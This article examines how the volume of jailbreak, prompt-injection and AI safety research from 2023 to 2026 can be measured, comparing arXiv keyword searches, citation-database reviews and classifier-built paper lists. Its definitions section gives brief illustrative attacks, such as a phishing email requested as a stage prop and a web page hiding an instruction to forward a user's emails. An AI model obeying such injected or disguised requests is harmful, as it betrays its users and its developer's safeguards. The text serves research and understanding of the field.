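# Growth of jailbreak research and where it was published, 2023 to 2026

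## What counts as a jailbreak paper and how such papers are published

A jailbreak is an input that makes a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce content its developer trained or configured it to refuse. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Users were trading jailbreaks online by December, and researchers began studying them in 2023. This research draws on computer security and the branch of machine learning that studies how models fail under deliberate attack, and it appears at conferences in both fields. Most of it appears first on arXiv, a public repository where researchers can post papers before peer review. Measuring how fast the literature has grown requires deciding which papers to count and which of a paper's several dates to use.

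### The terms

If a chatbot refuses to write a phishing email but writes it when asked for the same email as a prop in a play, the second request is a jailbreak. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study of prompts from online forums and websites, uses the word in nearly this sense, for a prompt that people design to get past a model's safeguards and draw out content the vendor's usage policy forbids.

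Red-teaming is the deliberate testing of a model for harmful or unwanted behaviour, by people or by software. For example, a company might pay doctors to try to get dangerous dosage advice out of its model before release. The doctors may try jailbreaks or just ask plain questions, so a paper on red-teaming need not contain a jailbreak, though many do. In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) treat red-teaming broadly, as a way of finding vulnerabilities in working applications.

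In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads so that the model acts against its user's or operator's wishes. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails, which an assistant follows when the user asks it to summarise the page. The user is the victim in this case but is normally the attacker in a jailbreak.

The two remaining terms were in use before ChatGPT existed. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a machine learning model makes a mistake. For example, changing a few pixels in a photograph of a stop sign might make a car's vision system read it as a speed limit sign. Adversarial robustness is how well a model withstands such inputs, and it is also the name of the research field. Many researchers treat jailbreaks as adversarial examples for language models, so a count of robustness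 papers may include jailbreak papers along with a lot of work on images that a count of jailbreak papers would leave out.

Prompt injection is harder to classify, because researchers disagree about whether it counts as jailbreaking. Shen and colleagues list it among the strategies that jailbreak prompts use. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) treat the two separately in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*. In 932 arXiv papers from 2023 to the first half of 2026, they found jailbreaks in 712 and prompt injection in 192. Only 863 of the papers contained any attack within the study's scope, so adding the two figures counts at least 41 papers twice.

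The other 69 papers contained no attack of the kind Iyer and colleagues were looking for. The team took its papers from a database kept by Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for language models and publishes no formal rules for inclusion. Iyer and colleagues applied stricter rules, counting only attacks made through a finished model's inputs and leaving out attacks that tamper with training. These rules exclude some papers that look central to the topic. A keyword search for "jailbreak" would find *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, by Rando and Tramèr, but its attack works through training data.

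A broad list can include papers that its heading doesn't describe. The "adversarial examples (AI)" directory on the writer Gwern Branwen's website includes two prompt-injection studies built on public games and contests, an interview-style study of red-teamers, and a user study of the reCAPTCHA tests that websites use to tell people from bots. A search for "jailbreak" in titles alone can miss relevant papers, including the source of the best-known automated jailbreak attack of 2023, whose title uses "adversarial attacks" instead. Totals also depend on whether papers on defences, benchmarks and surveys count, or only papers with a new attack. Any of these choices is defensible, but they give different totals, so a growth figure means little without a statement of what was counted.

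### Routes to publication and their delays

The quickest way to publish a jailbreak paper is as a preprint, which authors post publicly before or without peer review. Posting on arXiv usually takes a few days. Authors choose a primary category, and the three most relevant here are Cryptography and Security, Machine Learning, and Computation and Language. The choice depends as much on the authors' home field as on the paper. The three papers whose histories follow are in different categories, one in each of these, so a count limited to any one of them would include only one of the papers.

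Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, the largest of which are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A main-conference paper is one that reviewers have accepted to the full programme. In 2025, ICML met from 13 to 19 July (Stanford AI Lab, 2025) and NeurIPS from 2 to 7 December (later Stanford AI Lab notice). Papers were due in late January for ICML and mid-May for NeurIPS, so a paper accepted at the first attempt was presented five to seven months after the deadline.

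The gap between preprint and meeting varies more than that, since some authors post when they submit and others only after acceptance. *Safety Pretraining* and *Antidistillation Sampling*, two papers by Alexander Robey, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues, appeared as preprints in April 2025, according to the CSAuthors bibliography *Alexander Robey*. ML Anthology's *Robey, Alexander* places both at NeurIPS that year, seven to eight months later. Robey's position paper on robots took about three months, from September to December. Its title changed from *Embodied AI: Emerging Risks and Opportunities for Policy Action* to *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, so software that matches records by exact title would count it as two papers.

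The four leading security conferences are USENIX Security, ACM CCS, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and NDSS. Jailbreak studies reached them by 2024, when Yu, Liu and colleagues presented *Don't Listen To Me*, an analysis of jailbreak prompts, at USENIX Security. These conferences take submissions in rounds, and the wait from submission to meeting is about half a year to most of a year, or longer if a paper is first rejected. IEEE SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning that first met in 2023, sits between the security and machine learning communities. The submission deadline for its 2026 meeting was 24 September 2025, six months before the start date of 23 March.

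Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, with lighter review and often no formal proceedings. Security conferences also host them. AISec's *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025), for example, took place alongside CCS in Taipei. Workshops review papers quickly. The R0-FoMo Workshop (2023), a NeurIPS workshop on the robustness of foundation models, closed for submissions on 7 October, was due to announce decisions on 27 October and met on 15 December. It limited papers to six pages, promised each at least two reviewers, and accepted work that was under review elsewhere. Its organisers called it non-archival, meaning that a paper shown there could still be submitted to a conference as new work. This is convenient for authors, but some papers will almost certainly appear again elsewhere, which makes it harder to count them accurately.

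Journals play a smaller part. The most important one for this topic is *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which takes submissions all year. Verma and colleagues posted their survey in July 2024 and published it there ten months later, in May 2025. A paper by Robey and co-authors on defending against multi-turn jailbreaks appeared as a preprint in March 2025, and its TMLR version is dated 2026, at least nine months later.

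### Three papers from 2023

GCG, an attack that generates jailbreaks by gradient-based search, comes from a paper without "jailbreak" in its title. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was posted in July 2023. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it only as a preprint, so a count of main-conference papers leaves it out. The dblp record also gives four authors, while arXiv now gives six, so a program that matches records by author list can fail to link the two. The paper is among the most influential in the field. Iyer and colleagues found GCG in 376 of the 932 papers they examined, under 29 different names, more often than any other attack.

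PAIR, an automated attack that needs only ordinary query access to its target, took longer to reach a main conference. Chao, Robey and colleagues posted the preprint, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, on 12 October 2023, and it was on the programme of the R0-FoMo Workshop two months later. They last revised the preprint in July 2024. Robey lists the paper's final venue as SaTML 2025 and dates the accompanying talk to 9 April, eighteen months after the preprint was posted. dblp's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)* gives the same date for the opening of the meeting.

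Two indexes of Robey's work give different dates for PAIR. ML Anthology lists it only as a 2023 NeurIPS workshop paper, while the CSAuthors page *Alexander Robey* lists it only as a 2025 SaTML paper. Merging the lists without matching titles counts PAIR twice, and using ML Anthology alone without workshop papers omits it. Excluding workshop papers also takes care, since ML Anthology's citation record for Chao and colleagues' PAIR paper has the type that normally marks a paper in conference proceedings. Other papers also appear under two venues. ML Anthology lists JailbreakBench, a benchmark, under both an ICML workshop and NeurIPS in 2024, and SmoothLLM, a defence, under a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and TMLR in 2025.

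The abstract of PAIR, by Chao and colleagues, also changed between versions. The workshop abstract includes the phrase "red teaming" but the abstract of the later arXiv version does not, so a search of abstracts for that phrase finds only the workshop version.

Shen and colleagues posted *Do Anything Now*, their study of online jailbreak prompts, on 7 August 2023 and revised it on 15 May 2024. The first version covered 6,387 prompts from six months. The revision covered 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks, so the accepted paper contains much that the 2023 preprint did not. It came out at CCS in October 2024, fourteen months after the first posting, and a library at Saarland University lists it at pages 1671 to 1685 of that year's proceedings. Other records are less reliable. NetApp, which employs one of the authors, lists the paper under "ACM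 CCS 2025" with a date of 10 December 2024, and CISPA, the German research centre where the others work, dates it to 7 August 2024. A count by year could therefore place the paper in 2023, 2024 or 2025, depending on which record it uses.

Between them the three papers can produce quite different growth curves:

| What is counted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints, by date of first posting | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
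| Main-conference papers, by date of meeting | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Papers at the four leading security conferences | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All preprint, workshop and conference records together | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The last row shows six records for three papers. A deduplicated count includes each paper once, however many versions or search terms match it, so the total is three. Whoever does the count still has to choose a year for each paper.

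### Counts, shares and classifier errors

Paper counts have risen for nearly every topic in machine learning since 2023, so a rising count of jailbreak papers may reflect more interest in jailbreaks or just more papers overall. A share, which is the count divided by the total number of papers in a larger set, helps to separate the two if that set suits the question. Iyer and colleagues found jailbreaks in 712 papers, which is 76% of their whole collection and 83% of the papers with an attack in scope. Neither figure measures jailbreaks' share of language model research generally, because the collection held only security papers.

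Most people who count jailbreak papers use a classifier rather than reading every paper. The classifier may be a keyword search, a statistical model or a language model with instructions. It can wrongly include a paper or miss one that belongs. Precision is the fraction of the papers it includes that are jailbreak papers, and recall is the fraction of all jailbreak papers that the classifier includes.

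Suppose a conference publishes 1,000 papers one year, 20 of them on jailbreaks, and 2,000 the next, 60 of them on jailbreaks. The number of jailbreak papers has tripled, but their share has risen only from 2% to 3%. Suppose also that a classifier picks out 65 papers from the second year, including 45 of the 60 on jailbreaks and 20 on other subjects. Its precision is 45 out of 65, or 69%, and its recall is 45 out of 60, or 75%. Its total of 65 is close to the true 60 only because the 20 wrong inclusions and 15 omissions partly cancel out. In any search for a rare topic among many papers, a low error rate on the other papers can still produce a large share of wrong results. Here the classifier was wrong about only 1% of the 1,940 papers on other subjects, but those errors make up almost a third of its list.

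Many classifiers give each paper a score, and someone has to choose a cut-off. A list on a Waseda University website, which continues security researcher Nicholas Carlini's long-running catalogue of adversarial example papers, shows every new arXiv paper that its model scores at 40% or more. A higher cut-off would shorten the list even if researchers had written the same papers. In testing, the model scored a relevant paper higher than an irrelevant one 99.8% of the time. That is an excellent result for ranking, but it does not show how many papers just above 40% are mistakes, or how many just below it belong on the list.

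A classifier that misses a quarter of the relevant papers every year undercounts them but doesn't change the growth rate, whereas missing a larger share of newer papers makes growth look slower than it was. Iyer and colleagues used a language model to extract the names of attacks from papers. In a sample they checked, all 76 extracted attacks were correct, but the model had missed 9 of the 85 attacks present. The missed attacks were mostly lesser-known, so the model may also miss more of the newest ones, which have had little time to become well known.

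## Keyword counts on arXiv and in citation databases

The simplest way to count a literature is to search a database for words its papers tend to use. Anyone can do this on arXiv for free in a few minutes. Citation databases such as Scopus and Web of Science, which index published journals and conference proceedings, offer a similar search. The totals depend on several choices, and changing just one can multiply the result.

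### How a keyword count works

Counting jailbreak papers on arXiv starts with choosing search terms. "Jailbreak" is the obvious one, but authors also write "jailbreaking", "jailbroken" and "adversarial prompts". Joining the terms with OR finds papers that match any of them, while AND finds only papers that match all of them.

A keyword count depends on which part of each paper is searched. Searching titles turns up few irrelevant papers but misses many relevant ones. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a survey of the companies' papers, combined a search of arXiv titles with the papers linked on each company's website. Readers then pointed out relevant papers that both methods had missed. The survey acknowledged this limitation but didn't add the papers, because adding them by hand would have treated some companies differently from others. Searching abstracts as well as titles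 finds more papers, and searching the full text finds still more, including papers that mention jailbreaks once in a list of related work.

Searchers on arXiv can also filter by category, using either a paper's primary category alone or any of its listed categories. They also need to choose which version's date to use, since PAIR, for example, first appeared on arXiv in 2023 but its latest version is from 2024. A complete query might cover papers with "jailbreak" or "jailbreaking" in the title or abstract, with Cryptography and Security, Machine Learning, or Computation and Language among their categories, and with a first version dated 2024. A published count that leaves out any of these details is hard to reproduce.

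The last step is to remove duplicates, which matters most when someone adds up the results of several searches. Suppose 600 papers match "jailbreak", 400 match "red teaming" and 150 match both. Adding the two results gives 1,000, but a single search for papers that match either term gives 850, because the sum counts 150 papers twice. If a growing share of papers use both terms, the sum also exaggerates growth.

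Adding an OR term to a search never lowers the number of results, so researchers who want to miss as few papers as possible search broadly and then remove the irrelevant ones. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) searched for language model papers at security conferences using eleven terms, including "prompt" and "learning", and then discarded the papers that were out of scope. "Learning" occurs in almost any machine learning paper, so the unfiltered count would have been a poor measure of how many papers were about language models.

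Some counts follow citations instead of keywords. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a forum post, started with about 350 AI safety papers and added roughly 8,000 more that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then read the 3,000 or so that it confidently classed as AI safety. This method can find papers that use unexpected words, but the author warns that growing a collection from an initial list biases it.

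*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the attack and defence papers cited in "systematisation of knowledge" papers, a type of survey common in computer security. Attack papers have outnumbered defence papers since about 2016. The gap was widest in 2021 and then appears to narrow, but the paper cautions against reading much into the narrowing, because surveys take a long time to write and publish and so cite little recent work. For the same reason, this method covers jailbreak research poorly, since nearly all of it is recent.

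### AI safety papers on arXiv, 2021 to 2025

A combined arXiv search for phrases specific to AI safety, counting each paper once, returns 351 papers from 2021, 427 from 2022, 890 from 2023, 2,191 from 2024 and 3,813 from 2025, a nearly elevenfold rise in four years. The count grew fastest in 2024, by 146%. Growth slowed to 74% in 2025, although that year still added the most papers.

These figures cover all of AI safety, not only jailbreaking. The compiler, who published them in 2026, also ran separate searches for 23 research directions, including red-teaming, but warns against adding up the counts because some directions are part of others and many papers match several. The search for adversarial work includes arXiv's Computer Vision category, so it probably counts attacks on image classifiers as well as on language models.

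The separate search for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, originally included the bare word "interpretability", which authors use throughout machine learning. Dropping that word cut the count severalfold. The narrower search found 69 papers from 2021 and 657 from 2025. A search for research on truthfulness mostly returned ordinary language-processing papers about factual errors, so the compiler left it out of the total for the field. The searches also widened during the project as lists of synonyms replaced exact phrases, and the compiler attributes much of the apparent jump in the separate counts to this. The final version applies the same method to every year. For the field as a whole, the compiler trusts only the combined search, and treats the shape of each curve as more reliable than its exact numbers.

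New vocabulary can distort keyword counts even when the search terms stay the same. Papers matching a search for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The search terms included "DPO", short for direct preference optimisation, but researchers only introduced that technique in 2023, so no paper from 2021 could have matched the term, however similar its subject. "Jailbreak" has a milder form of the same problem. The word is much older, but few people applied it to language models before ChatGPT, so a count that starts in 2022 starts close to zero and makes almost any later figure look like a huge increase. Growth from 2023 onwards is more informative.

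Iyer and colleagues found 712 jailbreak papers, which is a minimum even without a count for the word "jailbreak" itself. Any arXiv search covering 2023 to mid-2026 that returned fewer would be missing some.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) compares research across venues such as NeurIPS and ICML. It reports that robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while interpretability and related work fell from 56% to 33%. If the mix of topics on arXiv shifted similarly, research on attacks and defences there has grown faster than the total number of safety papers.

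A broader definition of AI safety gives a much higher count. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, trained a model to identify articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023. The annual number rose 312%, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. ETO warns that its figures are estimates and that its model produces some false positives. The combined arXiv search found only 1,668 papers from 2021 to 2023. Much of the difference comes from the definition, though ETO also searches a much larger pool of articles than arXiv holds.

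### Safety papers and the growth of language model research

All of these series rose while AI research as a whole was growing quickly and research on language models was growing even faster. The best figures for comparison come from *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on the limitations of large language models. They collected all 227,257 arXiv papers from January 2022 to March 2025 in the Computation and Language, Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and Computer Vision categories. Of these, 55,475 had at least one of 90 language model keywords in the title or abstract.

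To choose the keywords, the team started with 50 papers about language models and 50 about other topics, and used software to suggest keywords for each abstract. They then calculated a log-likelihood ratio for each keyword, which measures how much more often a term appears in one set than chance would explain, and kept those that scored 25 or more. In the usual form of this score, with two sets of equal size, a term that appears 20 times in one set and never in the other scores about 28, while one that appears only 15 times scores about 21 and is rejected. The team repeated the process with more papers, raising the threshold as fewer new terms appeared.

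Setting these totals beside the combined safety search gives a rough idea of how much of the growth is specific to safety:

| arXiv papers | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Growth, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers in the four categories | 52,642 | 66,179 | 85,645 | 1.6 times |
| Papers matching a language model keyword | 5,726 | 13,361 | 27,700 | 4.8 times |
| AI safety papers, combined search | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 5.1 times |
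| Safety papers per 100 papers in the four categories | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 times |
| Safety papers per 100 language model papers | 7.5 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 1.1 times |

In two years, safety papers became about three times as common relative to AI papers in general, but barely gained relative to language model papers. The last two rows are ratios rather than true shares, because the safety search was run separately and included some papers unrelated to language models. Still, safety research probably grew largely because language model research did.

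The keyword filter also lets in some papers that aren't about language models, because its list includes phrases such as "mathematical reasoning", which people used long before chatbots. Kostikova and colleagues therefore used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to check every abstract that passed the filter. It classified 11,416 of the 55,475 abstracts (21%) as not mentioning language models. Some of those rejections were wrong, since in a test against human ratings it had missed 21 abstracts that did discuss language models.

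The correction changes the trend as well as the total. By keywords alone, language model papers rose 3.5-fold, from 11% of the collection in 2022 to 38% in early 2025. With the model's check applied, the share rose nearly eightfold, to roughly 30%. The two comparisons start from slightly different points, but the size of the gap suggests that the filter's errors were concentrated in the early years, when there were few real language model papers. If so, language model research grew faster between 2022 and 2024 than the table shows, and safety papers may have grown more slowly than it did.

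The choice of denominator also matters because language models had spread further in some fields than in others. By early 2025, around 80% of papers in Computation and Language were about language models, compared with fewer than 20% in Machine Learning and in Computer Vision. The share of Machine Learning papers about jailbreaks could therefore still rise considerably just because more of the field was taking up language models, while in Computation and Language most of that shift had already happened.

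### What the security category contains

Kostikova and colleagues also had Llama rate how much each abstract discussed limitations, from 0 to 5. A rating of 2 meant a brief mention, often to justify a new method, and a rating of 3 meant moderate detail on one or two limitations. The 12,261 arXiv papers rated 3 or higher counted as limitation research. On a sample of 445 papers, the model's ratings agreed with people's almost as well as people's agreed with each other (0.74 against 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). Most disagreements were by one point, which could affect the count because 20,810 arXiv papers were rated 2, just below the cut-off. Raising a tenth of them to 3 would have made the limitation literature 17% larger.

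The researchers then sorted the limitation papers by topic in two ways. HDBSCAN, a clustering method that puts each paper in at most one group, placed 15.9% of them under security risks, or about 1,950 papers in three and a quarter years. This group is much wider than jailbreaking. It also includes adversarial prompts, backdoors and privacy attacks such as extracting training data, and one of the examples given is an attack on software that detects machine-written text.

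The other method, LlooM, uses a language model to propose topics and then decide which apply to each paper. Under this method, which treats privacy as a separate topic, security rose from around 9% of limitation papers to 11%. An overall share of 10% would be about 1,200 papers, so the two methods differ by several hundred papers on the same set of abstracts.

The rise from 9% to 11% is small compared with the growth in the safety series, but it is a share of limitation papers, which were themselves increasing quickly. By early 2025 they made up about 30% of language model papers on arXiv. Combining the two shares suggests that security accounted for around 3% of language model papers, or roughly 225 papers, in the first three months of 2025. In 2023 alone, security's share of language model papers rose by 163%, while AI safety as a whole fell slightly relative to language model papers in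 the table above. The early percentages are based on small numbers, since most topics had fewer than 100 arXiv papers before the second quarter of 2023.

These security totals probably undercount jailbreak papers, because the team didn't search the Cryptography and Security category, one of the main categories for jailbreak research. The collection includes papers from that category only if they were also listed in one of the four searched categories. Security topics dominate among the included papers whose main category is Cryptography and Security. Nobody can tell from the collection how many others are missing.

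### Reviews built on citation databases

Reviews that use citation databases generally find far fewer papers. For *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Singh and Gupta (2026) searched Scopus and Web of Science for work from 2021 to 2025. Each paper had to mention large language models, use "security", "vulnerability" or "vulnerabilities", and name at least one problem from a list that included "jailbreak", "jailbreaking", "prompt injection", "data leakage", "membership inference" and "model inversion". The searches returned 475 records, and removing 65 duplicates left 410.

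None of the 410 papers dates from 2021. The yearly count was small in 2022, rose in 2023 and climbed steeply in 2024 and 2025. Most of the papers were less than a year old when the pair retrieved them. They didn't screen papers by hand, so some may mention an attack only in passing, and several of the listed terms concern privacy rather than jailbreaks. The search would also miss a jailbreak paper whose abstract mentions "safety" but not "security" or "vulnerabilities".

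Singh and Gupta put average growth at 114.07% a year. They used the standard formula for compound growth, (N_t / N_0)^(1/t) − 1, where N_0 is the number of papers in the first year, N_t the number in the last and t the number of years between them. The printed version swaps the first and last years. A rate of 114.07% is exactly what a 21-fold rise over four years gives, which strongly suggests that the calculation ran from 2022 to 2026 and ended with a small batch of papers that the databases had indexed early under a 2026 date. If so, the rate depends on how many of these papers were available when Singh and Gupta searched, and growth from 2022 to 2025 was probably much faster.

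The largest source was *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*, a Springer series that publishes proceedings from many conferences, with 34 papers. The annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics had 24, and NeurIPS, the AAAI conference and the journal *IEEE Access* had 10 each. None of the four leading security conferences is among the eight largest sources. Only 20 of the papers (4.9%) had authors in more than one country. That share is surprisingly low, perhaps partly because many fields in the merged data reportedly had gaps.

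The best available figures by country cover all of AI safety, as ETO defines it. From 2019 to 2024, ETO counts 11,829 articles with at least one author in the United States, or 21% of the total, and 6,772 with at least one in China, or 12%. Over that period, annual output rose 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India, which started from a low base. A ranking for jailbreak papers alone could look quite different.

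Another review of citation databases found far more papers, mainly because of its search method. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) was meant to cover automated red-teaming from 2022 to 2025, using searches of Scopus, Web of Science, IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar. Its Scopus query joined 19 terms with OR, including "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" but also "automated", "algorithmic" and "profanity". The query would match any open-access computer science paper in English with the word "automated" in its abstract.

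Srivastava and colleagues got 35,396 records from Scopus alone, at least 75 times as many as Singh and Gupta did, despite excluding papers that weren't open access. Google Scholar returned 1.25 million. The team kept only the top 500 to 1,000 results from each database, for a total of 4,340. Of these, 376 were from 2022, 569 from 2023, 2,043 from 2024 and 1,352 from 2025, which the review describes as roughly a threefold increase.

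The four yearly figures add up to exactly 4,340, so they show how the top search results were spread across the years and are a poor measure of how many papers researchers wrote. They also depend on how each database ranks results, and a paper that appears in three databases may count three times. The jump in 2024 and the fall in 2025 are therefore weak evidence that research grew and then declined. Many of the retrieved papers also seem to be about something other than jailbreaks, since they often mentioned the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet but rarely mentioned benchmarks for red-teaming language models.

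Srivastava and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the yearly numbers from each database and reported R², which measures how closely the points follow the line. R² was 0.96 for Google Scholar, 0.87 for Web of Science, 0.78 for IEEE Xplore and 0.75 for Scopus. The review gives 0.0884 for the ACM Digital Library but describes the relationship as strong, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place. R² doesn't measure how steep the line is, so a database that went from 100 papers to 101, 102 and 103 would have an R² of 1. With only four points per database, these figures add very little to the claim of rapid growth.

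### Why arXiv searches find more

Singh and Gupta found 410 papers in citation databases. The security group that Kostikova and colleagues identified with HDBSCAN covers a similar range of attacks on language models and has about 1,950 arXiv papers, nearly five times as many, even though it stops nine months earlier and omits papers listed only under Cryptography and Security. This is a fairer comparison than one with the 3,813 safety papers on arXiv in 2025 alone, because most of those may have nothing to do with jailbreaks, prompt injection or privacy attacks.

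Part of that gap exists because much of this research is only on arXiv. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2024), a review mainly of how people use language models for security work, included preprints, which made up 61% of its 127 papers. Some of those preprints will have since appeared in a journal or at a conference, so the preprint share should be lower for older work and higher for the newest.

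Publication delay widens the gap in a fast-growing field. If preprints double every year and take a year to become indexed publications, the citation databases will always show about half the current number, even if every paper is eventually published. They would show the correct growth rate, but a year late. The rest of the gap probably comes from the search terms. Singh and Gupta required a match on all three lists, whereas Kostikova and colleagues searched broadly and used a model to read the abstracts.

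Srivastava and colleagues left out arXiv because its papers haven't been through peer review, though they may have included some anyway, since Google Scholar indexes preprints. Excluding preprints makes sense for a review that relies on the findings of the papers it covers, but it removes a large part of the evidence for how much research people are doing and when.

### arXiv's rule on surveys and position papers

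A change at arXiv also complicates counts from late 2025 onwards. On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that it would consider computer science survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Authors must supply proof of acceptance, The Decoder reported, and arXiv will probably reject submissions without it. arXiv described this as firmer enforcement of existing policy. It said it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and that language models had made such papers quick and easy to write.

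The rule doesn't apply to ordinary research papers, so researchers can still post a paper presenting a new jailbreak or defence on the day they finish it. 404 Media first implied that arXiv had stopped taking any computer science paper still under review, but later corrected its story.

Keyword searches count surveys, so the rule should lower later totals somewhat. Some surveys of jailbreaking will never appear on arXiv, and others will appear months late, possibly in a different calendar year. The effect on 2025 is small because only the last two months fall under the announcement, but the effect on 2026 could be noticeable. The four categories that Kostikova and colleagues searched received about 7,600 papers a month in early 2025, so losing a few hundred surveys a month across computer science would lower the overall total by a few per cent. The effect on jailbreak papers could be larger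 or smaller, depending on what share of them are surveys. Anyone comparing 2026 with earlier years can avoid most of the problem by removing surveys and position papers from both.

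## How much adversarial robustness research concerns language models

Searches for jailbreak or safety papers show how fast those topics are growing, but measuring how much of the older field of adversarial robustness has turned to language models requires a list of robustness papers covering every kind of model. Rando and colleagues write in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) that the field's focus has shifted to language models and other generative models. The longest-running list of the field's papers offers a way to check this claim.

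### Carlini's list

Nicholas Carlini began publishing a list of adversarial example papers in 2019. He aimed to include every arXiv paper that was mainly about adversarial examples or used them extensively, whatever its quality.

Peter Lorenz, who took the idea from Carlini, runs a similar list with the same rule and describes the process in *Adversrial Examples (Related Work)*. Software adds new arXiv papers, each with a probability from a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order. About twice a week, Lorenz removes the off-topic papers. Carlini's list worked in much the same way.

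Two people applying the rule could disagree about some language model jailbreaks. A jailbreak that adds a string of odd characters to a request looks a lot like an adversarial example, but a jailbreak written as a made-up story looks much less like one. Lorenz (2024) also gives a timeline of common attack methods from 2014 to 2024. Researchers developed all of them for image models, and the timeline doesn't include GCG, the best-known automated jailbreak attack.

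Carlini's list had more than 1,000 entries by November 2019, when Carlini (2018) last updated the reading list that links to it. It had 13,697 when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. The list therefore grew by at most about 182 papers a month on average over almost six years. The monthly rate was probably higher at the end than at the start, but two totals can't show how it changed.

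A separate search gives a similar total. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 612,495 arXiv papers from the previous ten years to build *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that tests whether language models can break published defences. A simple text classifier cut these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, or about one paper in 60. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then picked out 1,652 possible defence papers, with instructions that favoured including too many over missing some. The team built the benchmark around image defences because there were so many.

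### The Waseda continuation

A group at Waseda University in Japan has continued the list from 15 September 2025, using software that collects new papers from arXiv every week. The group trained its classifier on Carlini's 13,697 entries, so the classifier's criteria for an adversarial example paper are based on Carlini's choices.

The classifier first weights each word in a paper using TF-IDF, a standard formula that gives more weight to words that appear often in that paper and in few others. In the usual version, a word that appears in 100 of 10,000 papers gets a rarity factor of ln(10,000/100), or 4.6. A word that appears in 8,000 gets 0.22, so each use of the rarer word counts about 20 times as much.

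A logistic regression model then multiplies each word's weight by a number learned in training. This number is positive for words typical of the old list and negative for words typical of other papers. The model adds up the results and converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A total of 0 gives a score of 50%. A paper needs a total of about −0.4 to reach the 40% cut-off and about 2.2 to reach 90%.

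Waseda University tested the classifier on papers kept out of training, and it ranked relevant papers above irrelevant ones 99.8% of the time (its AUC). The relevant papers in the test also came from the old list, so the result shows that the classifier can recognise the kind of paper Carlini had already collected. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier can recognise kinds of paper that have become common since.

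By 1 September 2026 the continuation had 2,806 papers, or about 244 a month. That is at least a third more than the old list's average, but the field may not have sped up after September 2025. If additions to Carlini's list had climbed steadily from 120 a month in late 2019 to 244 in September 2025, their average would also have been 182, and the continuation would have carried on at the final rate. The latest months show no growth either, with 220 papers in July 2026 and 226 in August, against an average of about 248 a month before that, although summer may be a slow season.

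Carlini removed irrelevant papers from his list by hand, while the continuation includes every paper the classifier scores at 40% or more. The continuation's August 2026 entries include two papers that Carlini would probably have removed, one on a mathematical game about allocating resources and one on measuring Spectre, a flaw in computer processors.

If six in ten papers with a score of 60% belong on the list, and likewise for other scores, adding up the scores gives a rough estimate of how many papers belong. For August the sum is about 152 out of 226. Waseda doesn't say that its scores are accurate in this sense, and the sum leaves out relevant papers below the cut-off. Still, 244 a month is probably too high for a direct comparison with Carlini's hand-checked list.

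### Language model papers in August 2026

The continuation doesn't sort papers by the type of model they study, but most titles make it clear. The following count is this reference's own, based on titles alone, and covers all 226 papers from August 2026 because the page orders each month's entries by score and the top of the list looks very different from the bottom.

The first group contains titles about language models, chatbots, retrieval systems built on them, and software agents. It also contains titles about jailbreaks and prompt injection, unless they mention images, video, speech or robots that rely on cameras. The second group contains titles about models that combine language with images or another medium, and about image generators that work from text prompts. The third contains titles about any other identifiable kind of model or data, including photographs, malware, network traffic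 and graphs. The fourth contains titles that don't clearly indicate the kind of model or data.

| Group | Papers | Share of all 226 | Share of the 186 with a clear title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only language models and agents | 85 | 38% | 46% |
| Multimodal models | 27 | 12% | 15% |
| Image and other models | 74 | 33% | 40% |
| Unclear | 40 | 18% | – |

Text-only language models and agents are the largest group, and with multimodal models they make up half the list. The largest group's share would reach 55% only if every unclear paper were about text-only language models. This is very unlikely, because many of the unclear titles concern adversarial training or backdoors in general, and researchers have usually tested such methods on images. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defences in computer vision* (2021) found that even at machine learning conferences, most papers on attacks and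 defences used visual models in their experiments.

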